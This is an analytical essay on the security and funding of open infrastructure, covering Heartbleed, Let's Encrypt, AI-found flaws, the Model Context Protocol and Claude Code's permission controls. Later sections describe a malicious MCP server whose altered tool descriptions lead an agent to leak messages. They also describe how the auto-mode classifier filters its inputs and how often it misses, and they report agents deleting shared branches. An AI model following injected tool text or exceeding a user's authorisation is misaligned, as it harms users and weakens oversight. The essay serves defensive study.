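OpenSSL is an open-source library for the encryption behind HTTPS, the secure form of web traffic. In 2014 much of the web depended on it. Its heartbeat feature lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short piece of data and stating the data's length. The other computer then sends the data back.

OpenSSL didn't check that a message was as long as its sender claimed. If an attacker sent one byte and claimed to have sent 60,000, the server replied with that byte and almost 60,000 more from adjacent memory. Those could include passwords or the private key the site used to prove its identity. The attacker could repeat the request as often as they liked, and it left no trace in ordinary logs. The flaw, Heartbleed, had been in released versions for two years when the project published a fix, little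 more than the missing length check, on 7 April 2014.

Halderman, Bailey and colleagues estimated that attackers could have read protected memory from 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS sites. Netcraft, an internet research company, found the heartbeat feature enabled on 17.5% of secure sites in general, which together used about half a million certificates. Both figures describe exposure, and nobody knows how many sites attackers actually exploited.

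The project had hardly any money. Steve Marquess, who ran the foundation that handled its finances, said shortly afterwards that it usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. It also sold support contracts, but those mostly paid for features that particular customers wanted. One developer worked on OpenSSL full time. Banks, online shops and makers of network equipment had built products on the library under a licence that required no payment and disclaimed all liability.

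OpenSSL had a worse form of the problem Ross Anderson described for antivirus software. A company that paid for a review of OpenSSL would have borne the whole cost, while its competitors received the corrected code free. Customers of the sites that used OpenSSL bore most of the loss from a flaw. Anyone could have read the faulty lines during those two years, but very few people had a reason to spend weeks looking for mistakes in the code.

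Companies fund some open-source security code. The LSM paper came from IBM, two smaller companies and a laboratory at Network Associates, which then owned McAfee. These employers had products or research contracts that depended on the hooks. OpenSSL worked well enough that none of its users felt an urgent need to pay for it until it failed. After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation persuaded a dozen or so large companies to pledge at least $100,000 a year each for three years to neglected projects, and some of that money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

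### Let's Encrypt: a free service with a budget

Besides fixing the library, any site whose private key might have leaked had to get a new certificate (the digital document that links a website's name to its key) and revoke the old one. A month after the announcement, only 43% of affected sites had obtained new certificates. Dumitraș (2014), who studied the aftermath with other researchers, says that many administrators didn't understand why they had to revoke the old ones, and that the whole process depended on site owners doing the work by hand.

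Before Let's Encrypt opened to the public in late 2015, a site owner usually had to buy a certificate, prove control of the domain name, install the files and remember to repeat the process before the certificate expired. Let's Encrypt made certificates free and automated most of that work. Software on the web server requests a certificate, and the service responds with a challenge, such as putting a particular file at a particular address on the site, which only someone in control of the site should be able to do. If the check succeeds, the service issues the certificate, and the software installs it and later renews it.

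Aas, Barnes and colleagues (2019) explain in *Let's Encrypt* that automation makes HTTPS easier to set up and configuration mistakes less likely. Hosting companies, content delivery networks and makers of web server software have built the Let's Encrypt service into their products, so many site owners have encryption without having asked for it. This overcomes the weakness of independent antivirus software, which protected only the people who bought it.

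The service grew quickly. *Let's Encrypt* reports that it had issued 538 million certificates for 223 million domain names by January 2019, when it had more currently valid certificates than all other browser-trusted authorities combined. Changelog's *Securing the web with Let's Encrypt* puts the total at one billion about a year later. Let's Encrypt says that by the end of 2025 it often issued ten million certificates in a day.

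The share of pages that Firefox users loaded over HTTPS rose from around 40% when Let's Encrypt opened to about 81% by early 2020. Let's Encrypt doesn't account for all of that increase. Google had begun to favour encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and from 2018 Chrome labelled unencrypted ones "Not secure". But small sites would have found it much harder to respond to that pressure if they had still needed to pay for a certificate and install it by hand.

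Let's Encrypt is funded differently from OpenSSL, and the difference seems to matter. EFF, the digital rights group, created the service with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and the University of Michigan. Cisco and Akamai were founding sponsors. A non-profit company, the Internet Security Research Group, runs it, so sponsors and donors support an organisation with staff and a budget. In early 2020 the organisation had 13 full-time employees and spent about $3.35 million a year to serve 192 million websites. That is less than two cents per site, down from nearly six cents in June 2017. Automation had made each additional site very cheap to serve.

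Sponsors of Let's Encrypt could also see what they were paying for. The service directly saves money for a hosting company that would otherwise have to handle certificates for thousands of customers, and if it ran out of funds, certificates would soon start expiring. A library that ran out of funds would keep working because each company already has its copy, so users would get no warning.

Let's Encrypt also answers to browser makers, which set rules for certificate authorities and can stop trusting one that breaks them, as Google did with Symantec's certificates in 2018. In February 2020, Let's Encrypt discovered that a bug had made it skip a required check on about three million certificates. Under the rules, it had five days to revoke them. It revoked more than half and left the rest in place for a while, because revoking them all would have broken too many websites. So even a well-run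 open service can become too widely used to switch off without serious disruption, much like Falcon at the airline that had installed it everywhere.

### AI-found flaws and the people who have to fix them

AI models have since made flaws much easier to find. At first, the main effect was many more bad reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bug bounty in January 2026 because so many AI-generated reports were worthless. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) describes a change that spring, when better models began to produce many reports of real flaws. Security reports and enquiries to OpenSSL rose from about nine a month to roughly 70. Torvalds said in May that the kernel's private security list had become "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people were finding the same flaws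 with the same tools.

Anthropic is the largest source with public figures. Its Project Glasswing uses Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and other Claude models to look for flaws in open-source code. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, cited the company's dashboard in June, and Anthropic (2026) has updated it since:

| | Late May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
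| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Some delay is normal, since maintainers need time to write and test a fix, and many of the reports are recent. Even more candidate flaws are waiting for review before they reach maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to assess, report and patch what the models find.

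Even the number of patches is in dispute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports an analysis by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. He counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard gives 629. Part of the difference may be fixes that Anthropic counts but hasn't yet published. He also found that 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries were duplicates and that Anthropic had withdrawn another 419.

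The quality of the reports depends on who checks them. The outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, though that figure includes flaws that somebody had already reported and ones the maintainers may never fix. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without an outside check, sometimes because maintainers had asked for everything. Stenberg received 45 reports through Glasswing. By early November he had spent time analysing 34 of them, of which 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity. Curl is an unusually well-examined program, so other projects may have different results.

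Sending a fix with the report probably helps. OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme works with maintainers throughout the process. It had developed 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458 (69%), according to 24-ore's *Raportet e sigurisë të krijuara me AI po mbingarkojnë mirëmbajtësit e programeve*, an Albanian account of reporting by CyberScoop. This rate can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 12%, because OpenAI counts only flaws for which it has already written a patch.

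Many projects are as thinly staffed as OpenSSL was. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. In September 2025, after years of work for little income, Nick Wellnhofer stepped down as maintainer of libxml2, a library that many operating systems use to read structured files. Old flaws also still turn up. In October 2026 IT Brew's *PHP vulnerability shows need for open-source maintenance* reported a severe one from 2014, the year of Heartbleed, in PHP, a language that runs much of the web.

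By Anderson's calculation, a defender with enough hours of testing finds a growing share of the bugs before an attacker does. AI provides those hours, but attackers can still exploit a bug that the defender has found and not fixed, and they can use a published fix to locate the flaw. The Atlantic Council cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

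### Akrites

The companies whose models find the flaws have begun to help pay for repairs. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others to help maintainers handle the reports of flaws. The Atlantic Council calls this a genuine start, but argues that finding and disclosing flaws is likely to fail as a strategy unless someone supports the projects' ability to respond.

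The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with founding members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Citi and JPMorganChase. Each member must contribute between one and ten engineers as well as a fee, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026). The members are setting up a shared team to receive reports, remove duplicates, work on fixes with the maintainers and keep the details confidential until a fix is ready. By August Akrites had received thousands of reports, about 30% of them duplicates, and its technical head expected the platform to start taking automated reports in September.

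The plan deals with two of OpenSSL's old problems because members pay regularly and don't wait for a disaster first. But it has worried some open-source developers. Akrites will act as "maintainer of last resort" for critical packages that have no active maintainer, and will publish fixes itself. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo Linux developer, had heard that it would also do this to projects that were merely too slow. Wheeler (2026) replied on the same mailing list that the announcement says no such thing, and that fixes go back to each project's original home. The announcement supports him, but it doesn't say who decides that a maintainer is no longer active. That could become contentious if a volunteer takes three months over a flaw that a bank wants fixed in a week.

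Akrites also has competition. Poireault counts at least five such efforts announced within about two months, including one from IBM and Red Hat and another from Chainguard. All three companies are also Akrites members. If each effort contacts maintainers separately, they will recreate the duplication that Akrites is meant to remove.

None of these efforts can make users install a fix. More than 300,000 public web servers were still vulnerable to Heartbleed in June 2014, ten weeks after the fix came out, and nearly 180,000 devices were still vulnerable in January 2017. JPMorganChase wants Akrites to measure its success by the number of patches organisations have installed, which is a much harder target than the number published. Let's Encrypt nearly solved this problem for certificates by having software renew them automatically. Automatic updates are riskier for OpenSSL or the Linux kernel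 because they can also spread a mistake to every machine at once, as CrowdStrike's did.

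## The Model Context Protocol: a connection standard whose security came later

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is open infrastructure that has had rich backers from the start, unlike OpenSSL, which became essential to the web before anyone had arranged to pay for it. Anthropic launched MCP on 25 November 2024, and in July 2026 its maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Despite this backing, the first version left most of the security work to the companies that built on it, and in 2026 Anthropic and a security vendor disagreed in public about whether that was good enough.

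### How MCP connects an agent to its tools

Without a shared standard, every agent needs its own connector for every service, so ten agents and fifty services could need 500 connectors. With MCP, each agent and each service implements the protocol once, for a total of 60 implementations.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as a search of a company's documents. The user runs an application called the host, such as a coding agent, which contains a client that communicates with the server. When the user connects a server, the client fetches the names and descriptions of its tools, and the harness adds them to the prompt. The client also passes the model's tool calls to the server and returns the results. The server's author therefore controls both the tool descriptions and the results that the model receives, and either can contain a prompt injection.

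A remote server is a web service that the client reaches over the network. A local server is a program on the user's computer. The host starts it and communicates with it through standard input and output (stdio), the channels programs use to pass text to each other. Using a remote server means sending data to a third party, though none of the third party's code runs on the user's machine. A local server can keep the data on the machine, but it runs third-party code there, usually with all the user's permissions.

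### What each revision added

Anthropic was aware of the danger. The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) describes tools as arbitrary code execution and sets out principles of consent. A host must get the user's explicit agreement before it calls any tool or gives the user's data to a server, and users should understand what a tool does before they authorise it. But the *Specification* also states that MCP can't enforce these principles itself, and that developers should build consent screens and access controls into their own applications.

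The consent principles are also weaker than they look, because they use a lower-case "must". Technical standards write binding requirements in capitals, as MUST, and this one states that such words have their formal meaning only in that form. A host that called tools without asking anyone would therefore break none of the formal requirements on that page. A year later, the Model Context Protocol (2025) specification still used lower case for the principle of user consent.

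The first version of the protocol had no standard for authorisation, the check on whether a client may use a server and on whose behalf. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) leaves clients and servers to agree on their own methods and says the developers were considering a standard one. The omission was partly excusable because early MCP was, as Akamai, which sells web security, describes it, a local tool for a single user, and a local server normally has only one client, the host that started it. But the first version could already connect to servers over HTTP, so a company could put a server on the internet with no standard way to check who was calling it.

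The first authorisation rules arrived on 26 March 2025, four months after the launch. They use OAuth, the standard behind web pages that ask a user to let one app into their account with another. In the usual case, the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorisation text has the client and server go through these steps:

1. The client contacts the server, which refuses the request because it carries no token.
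2. The client opens a browser, where the user signs in and approves the access.
3. The client receives a token that stands for that approval.
4. The client sends the token with every later request, and the server checks it before answering.

The rules were optional, and developers of local servers were instructed to take credentials from the computer's environment instead of following them. The Model Context Protocol's changelog for March 2025 also lists the addition of labels that mark a server's tools as read-only or destructive. A host can use these labels to decide when to ask the user, but the server's author writes them, so a dishonest author can mark a destructive tool as harmless.

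The March rules didn't ensure that a token worked only with the server it was meant for, so a malicious server might obtain one that worked elsewhere. According to the Model Context Protocol's changelog, the June 2025 revision requires clients to name the server each token is for. It also gave servers a standard way to identify to clients the authorisation server (the service that signs users in) they rely on. The project published its first page of security best practices at the same time.

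The November 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol dealt with permissions and client identity. Its changelog lists incremental consent, which lets a client ask for a few permissions first and go back to the user when a task needs more. In ordinary OAuth, developers register their app with each service in advance. MCP clients often connect to servers their developers have never heard of, so the March rules had encouraged automatic registration. Paul Carleton, an MCP maintainer at Anthropic, objected that this loses the trust created by advance registration and that attackers can trick users into granting access, according to an article from the Agentic AI Foundation. The November revision recommended that a client publish its details at a web address, where the authorisation server can look them up.

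The latest revision, of 28 July 2026, deprecated automatic registration, though it still works for now. According to the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog, a client may no longer reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. Clients must also check which authorisation server answered a sign-in, because a client that uses several could otherwise send a secret code to the wrong one. Clients can't always do this, because the rules recommend but don't require that authorisation servers identify themselves.

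Server identity has advanced least. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* credits the November 2025 revision with adding it, but the closest items in that revision's changelog are icons and an optional description. Since July 2026 every server has had to give its identity on request, but the information is self-reported. An HTTPS certificate proves which domain name a client has reached. None of the changelogs requires proof of who runs a server or that its tools match their descriptions.

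| Protection | When the specification added it | Time after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Consent before tool calls, as a principle | November 2024 | None |
| Authorisation for remote servers, optional | March 2025 | 4 months |
| Tokens requested for one named server | June 2025 | Nearly 7 months |
| Consent to further permissions as a task needs them | November 2025 | 12 months |
| Client credentials tied to one authorisation server | July 2026 | 20 months |
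| Enforcement of consent by the protocol itself | Not yet | |
| Proof of who runs a server | Not yet | |

Developers then took more time to adopt the rules. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 revision as more widely implemented than the November one. WorkOS (2026), which sells sign-in software, wrote in September that many developers still didn't name the intended server in token requests, fifteen months after this became compulsory, and often left out the matching check on the server. Naming the server in the request does little good if the server accepts tokens meant for another one.

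The July revision makes independent enforcement easier. Each HTTP request to a remote server now includes the method and tool name in its headers, which are labels sent with the request. A gateway between client and server can therefore block a particular tool without reading the message itself. It would still have to read the message to determine what the agent is using the tool to do, and local servers don't use these headers.

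### What a connected server can do

Most of these rules concern who may use a server and put few limits on what the server does once a user has connected it. This was one of the main complaints of the NSA, the agency that built SELinux, when it reviewed MCP in May 2026. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) concludes that adoption has "outpaced the development of its security model" and that safety depends more on careful implementation than on guarantees in the protocol. The review also found that many implementations had no authentication.

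The NSA describes a demonstration in which researchers connected one agent to a trusted server that could read the user's WhatsApp messages and to a second, malicious server. The malicious server couldn't access WhatsApp itself, but its tool descriptions led the agent to hand over the messages. It showed a harmless description when the user installed it and switched to a malicious one after its second use, so reading the description carefully before agreeing would not have protected the user.

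Consent can also be too broad. In another case the NSA cites, users of a GitHub server gave it access to everything they could reach, public or private. A malicious tool could then read a private project and publish its contents in a public one. The later rules on incremental consent help prevent this if the developer divides up the permissions sensibly, but they don't help with the server that changes its description. The July changelog contains no rule that a host must ask for consent again after such a change.

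Most of the NSA's remedies are for deployers to carry out. It advises them to sandbox each tool, using SELinux, AppArmor or the Windows equivalent, and to filter outgoing connections to stop stolen data from leaving. It prefers local servers for private data, and is cautious about security proxies built for MCP because it considers them immature. The advice is sound, but deployers who follow it are building the enforcement that the protocol leaves out. MCP's developers ask each host to write its own check, whereas Linux's developers put the hooks in the kernel, where every module could rely on them.

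### Who can change the protocol

On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic had co-founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Bloomberg supported it. By then MCP had more than 10,000 active public servers, and OpenAI and Google used it in their own products. Rivals have less reason to worry about depending on a standard that a foundation owns.

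The transfer had little effect on who makes the technical decisions, as the Model Context Protocol (2025) maintainers told users at the time. The foundation's board decides on money, members and new projects. MCP kept the structure it had adopted that July, which the Model Context Protocol governance document sets out:

- Anyone can propose a change to the specification. The Model Context Protocol (2025) post that introduced this process explains that a proposal also needs a sponsor.
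- Maintainers look after particular parts, such as the software kit for one programming language.
- Core Maintainers vote on proposals and can overrule a Maintainer by majority. The document names six.
- Lead Maintainers can veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers. There are two.

Both Lead Maintainers work for Anthropic. David Soria Parra co-invented the protocol, and Den Delimarsky, who co-wrote its authorisation rules, joined him in the role in April 2026. The post announcing Delimarsky's appointment also named Clare Liguori of Amazon's cloud business as a Core Maintainer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Only Lead Maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve them.

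The Stack quotes the Linux Foundation's assurance that no single member can "steer things unilaterally". This is true in the sense that people hold seats as individuals, not as representatives of Anthropic. But if both people with a veto have the same employer, other companies have to trust them to use that power for the protocol's benefit. Torvalds has comparable power over Linux, but he works for the Linux Foundation rather than a company that sells Linux products.

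There are some limits on how Anthropic's employees could use this power. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and develop it separately. That would be expensive, because a connection standard is valuable when everyone uses the same one, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon could probably afford it. The maintainers must also record their decisions where every maintainer can see them. Neither the licence nor this rule makes anyone responsible for a security flaw, and the foundation cannot order a repair. European law gives the stewards of open-source projects some duties, which a later section covers.

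### The dispute over local servers

OX Security, the vendor whose survey of MCP servers appears in the first section, tested that arrangement in April 2026 by disclosing what it called a critical flaw at the core of MCP. Tech Newsday's *Researchers warn Anthropic protocol flaw could expose up to 200,000 servers* (2026) reports that OX had first raised the matter in November 2025, just before Anthropic gave the protocol away.

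The flaw concerns how a local server starts. The host reads a configuration entry that names a program, and MCP's official software development kit (SDK), the library that developers build into their products, starts that program. If the program isn't an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but by then the program has run. This is harmless when the user writes the entry, because the user could have run the program anyway. But some applications let other people write the entry, which lets them run programs of their choice on the machine that hosts the application.

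OX came across the problem in GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent with a settings page for adding servers, and then found it in many other products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* gives its own estimates of the scale:

- more than 150 million downloads of affected software
- more than 7,000 servers that anyone can reach from the internet
- up to 200,000 vulnerable instances in total
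- ten CVEs, which are entries in the public catalogue of software flaws
- nine of the eleven MCP registries, the directories where users find servers, accepting a test entry

The first three figures are weaker evidence than they seem. MCP's two most popular SDKs had each passed a billion downloads by July 2026 because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. A reachable server may not be exploitable, and 200,000 is an upper limit. The CVEs are firmer evidence because each concerns a particular product, and OX's demonstration that it could run commands on six companies' live services is also firmer evidence. By August, OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* listed twelve CVEs of its own and five reported by other researchers, which OX traces to the same cause.

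OX is less consistent about coding agents. In one list in its report, it describes both Windsurf and Cursor as open to attack without any user action, but in its FAQ it says this was true only of Windsurf. The advisory matches the narrower claim. In the other coding tools tested, the user had to approve at least one change, though perhaps without seeing what the change would do.

### What Anthropic said

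Much of the coverage attributes a fuller answer to Anthropic than the company's published words support. OX quotes only the word "expected". ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* quotes one whole sentence from Anthropic's reply to OX, in which the company said it did "not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the user has to approve the change to the file.

OX also reports, without quoting Anthropic directly, that the company called the design a secure default and made developers responsible for cleaning up their input. ITPro, also paraphrasing, adds that Anthropic later updated its security policy to urge caution with local servers and leave responsibility with developers.

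The sentence that ITPro quotes makes sense for a coding agent, because the user can refuse when the agent tries to edit the configuration file. It doesn't fit a web application in which a stranger fills in a form and nobody is asked for approval. OX had reported problems in Claude Code as well as the protocol, so Anthropic may have been responding only about Claude Code. If it was responding about the SDK, it left out the worst cases.

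OX lists LangChain, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cursor and the developers of Google's Gemini CLI among those who, like Anthropic, rejected the report. Some replied that their product exists to let users run code, others that they only supply a layer for developers to secure, and others that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but points out that an attacker could still use the computing power inside it. Accepting the report would have meant work for several of these companies, so their agreement isn't quite independent support for Anthropic, but it does show that rejecting the report was common among people who build these tools.

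### Repairing the SDK or repairing each application

OX Security wanted the repair made in the SDK, so that every product built on it would be protected at once. The company suggests two ways to do this in its report. The SDK could start only commands that the developer had listed in advance, with users choosing from the list. Or it could start whatever command an entry named, but only if the developer had set an option with an alarming name, something like "allow unsafe command execution".

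The best argument for an upstream repair is that so many developers made the same mistake separately. It even appeared in MCP's own testing tool, MCP Inspector, whose flaw OX includes among the five related CVEs. OX's researchers told ITPro that "developers are not security engineers", and a developer adding MCP to a product for the first time can hardly be expected to avoid a mistake made by the people closest to the protocol.

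Downstream developers have also been slow to make repairs. Of the ten flaws in OX's original table, they had patched three and added a warning for one, while the other six had been reported but not fixed. The developers of LangFlow, an agent-building tool that IBM owns, took from 11 January to 18 March to acknowledge the report about it, and OX had found more than 900 copies of the tool on the open internet. Like site owners after Heartbleed, developers must each act separately, but they have no corrected version of the shared library to install.

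The main technical defence of Anthropic is that the feature is meant to start programs. A developer of agent harnesses made this case in the readers' comments under Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Model Context Protocol includes a critical remote code execution vulnerability*. The argument is good, although an anonymous comment carries no authority. Local servers can be programs of any kind, so a short list of permitted commands would stop legitimate servers from working. It also wouldn't stop a malicious publisher who supplies both the entry and the server, because they could use an ordinary command and put the harmful code in the server.

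OX's own results support part of this. Flowise, another agent-building tool, already allowed only certain commands, but OX bypassed this restriction because some permitted programs can start other programs. OX concludes that filters added by each application aren't enough. But a list of allowed commands in the SDK would fail in the same way unless it specified the whole command, including its arguments.

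Abderrahmane Smimite works on CISO Assistant, a compliance tool with its own MCP server. In *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, he says OX's report is worth reading but its headline is broader than the finding. He places the flaw in hosts that accept configuration from untrusted people, and notes that the affected products on OX's list are all hosts or similar software. His reading fits the CVEs, none of which names the SDK, but it is less fair to OX's argument that the SDK makes the mistake too easy.

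When Smimite checked his own server, he found that the flaw OX reported didn't apply, because the server never starts other servers. But he also found a sample configuration file that held an access token in plain text and switched off certificate checks. Repairing the SDK would have fixed neither problem, since neither involves how a local server starts.

How much an upstream repair would achieve depends on who writes the entry:

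| Who writes the entry | Would a fixed list of commands in the SDK help? |
|---|---|
| A visitor to a web application | Yes. The visitor could choose only from servers that the developer had approved |
| A coding agent that has read injected text | Partly. Users want to add servers that the developer never listed, so the tool needs another way to tell their choices from the attacker's |
| The publisher of a server in a registry | No. The harmful code can be in the server itself |

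OX was right that the SDK could prevent a common and serious mistake, but wrong to suggest that one change would protect everyone. The registry result, probably the most alarming number in the report, is about directories that list servers without checking them properly, and only their operators can fix that.

The option with "unsafe" in its name looks like the better of OX's proposals. It wouldn't block an attack by itself, and the developer of a coding agent would have to switch it on anyway. But someone building a web form would at least have to type "unsafe" before connecting the form to a function that starts programs. Every existing product with local servers would need a small change, though MCP's maintainers accepted a bigger disruption in July 2026, when they removed the handshake that used to open every connection.

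Jake Moore of ESET, another security company, told ITPro that this is what happens when a standard is "built for capability before control". Capability did come first, and Anthropic had the same commercial reasons to launch early as Microsoft had with Windows. But finishing the authorisation rules sooner would not have been enough to control local servers, because those rules establish who is calling a server, while the dispute is about which programs a host may start. Only the host can determine whether an entry came from its user or from a stranger.

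### Since the report

The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 changelog, published three months after OX's report, lists no change to how local servers start, and the protocol's blog showed no later revision as of 23 November. In August, OX's advisory still listed its report on the protocol as rejected. OX, an independent supplier, has added detection of the unsafe pattern to its paid product, although it had wanted everyone to get this check free.

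Tom's Hardware points out that Anthropic still maintains the official SDKs, even though the Linux Foundation now hosts MCP. The governance document describes a slightly more open arrangement, in which each SDK has its own maintainers, who can make decisions in their area unless someone more senior overrules them. An outsider could propose OX's option without asking Anthropic as a company, but two Anthropic employees could still veto it.

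## Security controls that agent vendors build into their products

MCP's developers left each host to ask for consent and stop dangerous tool calls. Anthropic and OpenAI make both the models and two of the best-known hosts, Claude Code and Codex, so they write much of that enforcement themselves. The two products have similar controls but apply them in a different order. Claude Code checks actions one at a time, while Codex puts the agent in a sandbox and asks for approval mainly when the agent tries to act outside it.

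### Permission rules and prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. A deny rule blocks a tool call, an ask rule makes Claude Code check with the user, and an allow rule lets the call through. Claude Code applies them in that order, so a deny rule overrides the other two. If a company denies all commands that manage its Amazon cloud account, a developer can't add an exception for a command that only lists files. Anthropic stresses in its documentation that Claude Code itself enforces these rules, so instructions in the prompt can influence what Claude tries to do but not what Claude Code allows.

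In manual mode, Claude Code shows the user any command that no rule covers and asks whether to run it, unless it recognises the command as read-only. The user can approve the command once, approve it and save a rule for similar commands, or refuse. Companies can also distribute managed settings that their developers can't override, for instance to disable the mode that skips prompts altogether.

Anthropic warns that a rule about a shell command isn't a security boundary around the program, because the rule applies to the text of the command. It recommends the sandbox for restrictions that have to hold. Some vendors' built-in rules have also failed without warning.

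### Do users read the prompts?

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%, which the company takes as a sign that many people click through by reflex.

A high approval rate is weak evidence by itself that users aren't reading the requests, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve them too. OpenAI's automatic reviewer examines each request it receives, yet it approved 713 of 720 (99%) in one internal sample.

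Anthropic's other figures are more convincing. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they object when they have something substantial to read. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created a standing rule for shell commands, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts switched off.

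Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if a tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved, and missed six that testers had refused.

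The comparison probably favors the classifier. The testers weren't working on their own code, so mistakes had no consequences for them, and a developer watching a live customer database would presumably be more careful. Anthropic was also using the result to justify a change to its product. The effect of fatigue is harder to dismiss, because it comes from comparing testers under the same artificial conditions. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The Frontier Model Forum similarly worries that approvals people click through may create "the illusion of oversight".

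### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic's answer to this problem is auto mode, in which a classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team customers. On 14 August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. When Claude requests a tool call, Claude Code goes through these steps:

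1. It applies the user's permission rules, but sets aside any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code.
2. It lets Claude read and search files, and edit files inside the project folder, where the user can review the changes through version control.
3. It sends most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. The classifier is a language model that first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to err towards blocking.
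4. If the first verdict is to block, the model considers the same action again and reasons step by step.
5. If the second verdict is also to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward approving an action. It also removes tool results, where injected text usually arrives. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, the classifier doesn't receive the file, but it can detect that the agent is sending passwords somewhere and that the user didn't ask for this. A separate filter scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning before the results reach Claude.

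By default, the classifier trusts only the project the user is working in, but a company can add its own storage and services. It has more than 20 rules about what to block, including mass deletion and turning off logging. The main difficulty is working out what the user has authorised. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a project), and the agent lists the branches on the shared server and starts to delete them. The classifier should block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

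### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's engineering post gives error rates for each stage:

| Test set | Cases | Kind of error | First verdict only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions from real sessions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to steal data | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

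Without the second stage, the product would block one harmless action in twelve, which would be intolerable over a long session. However, the second stage also lets through more dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the resulting miss rate of 17% "the honest number". With only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed.

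In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change that did more good than harm. So the company acknowledges that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who had switched prompts off, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

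Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to test later versions of the classifier. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly with attacks that Anthropic had never seen, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

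Trajectory Labs, another outside tester, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, which makes 720 attempts against each model:

| Agent and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode (three models) | 0% |
| Claude Code, no permission checks (average of Anthropic's latest models) | 0.09% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, full access | 19.03% |

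The second row suggests that the models' training stopped nearly all the attacks, although Anthropic presents the first row as a success for auto mode. If the average covers the same three models, 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the classifier almost nothing to catch. The comparison with Codex also calls for some caution, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products and didn't test the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published the results.

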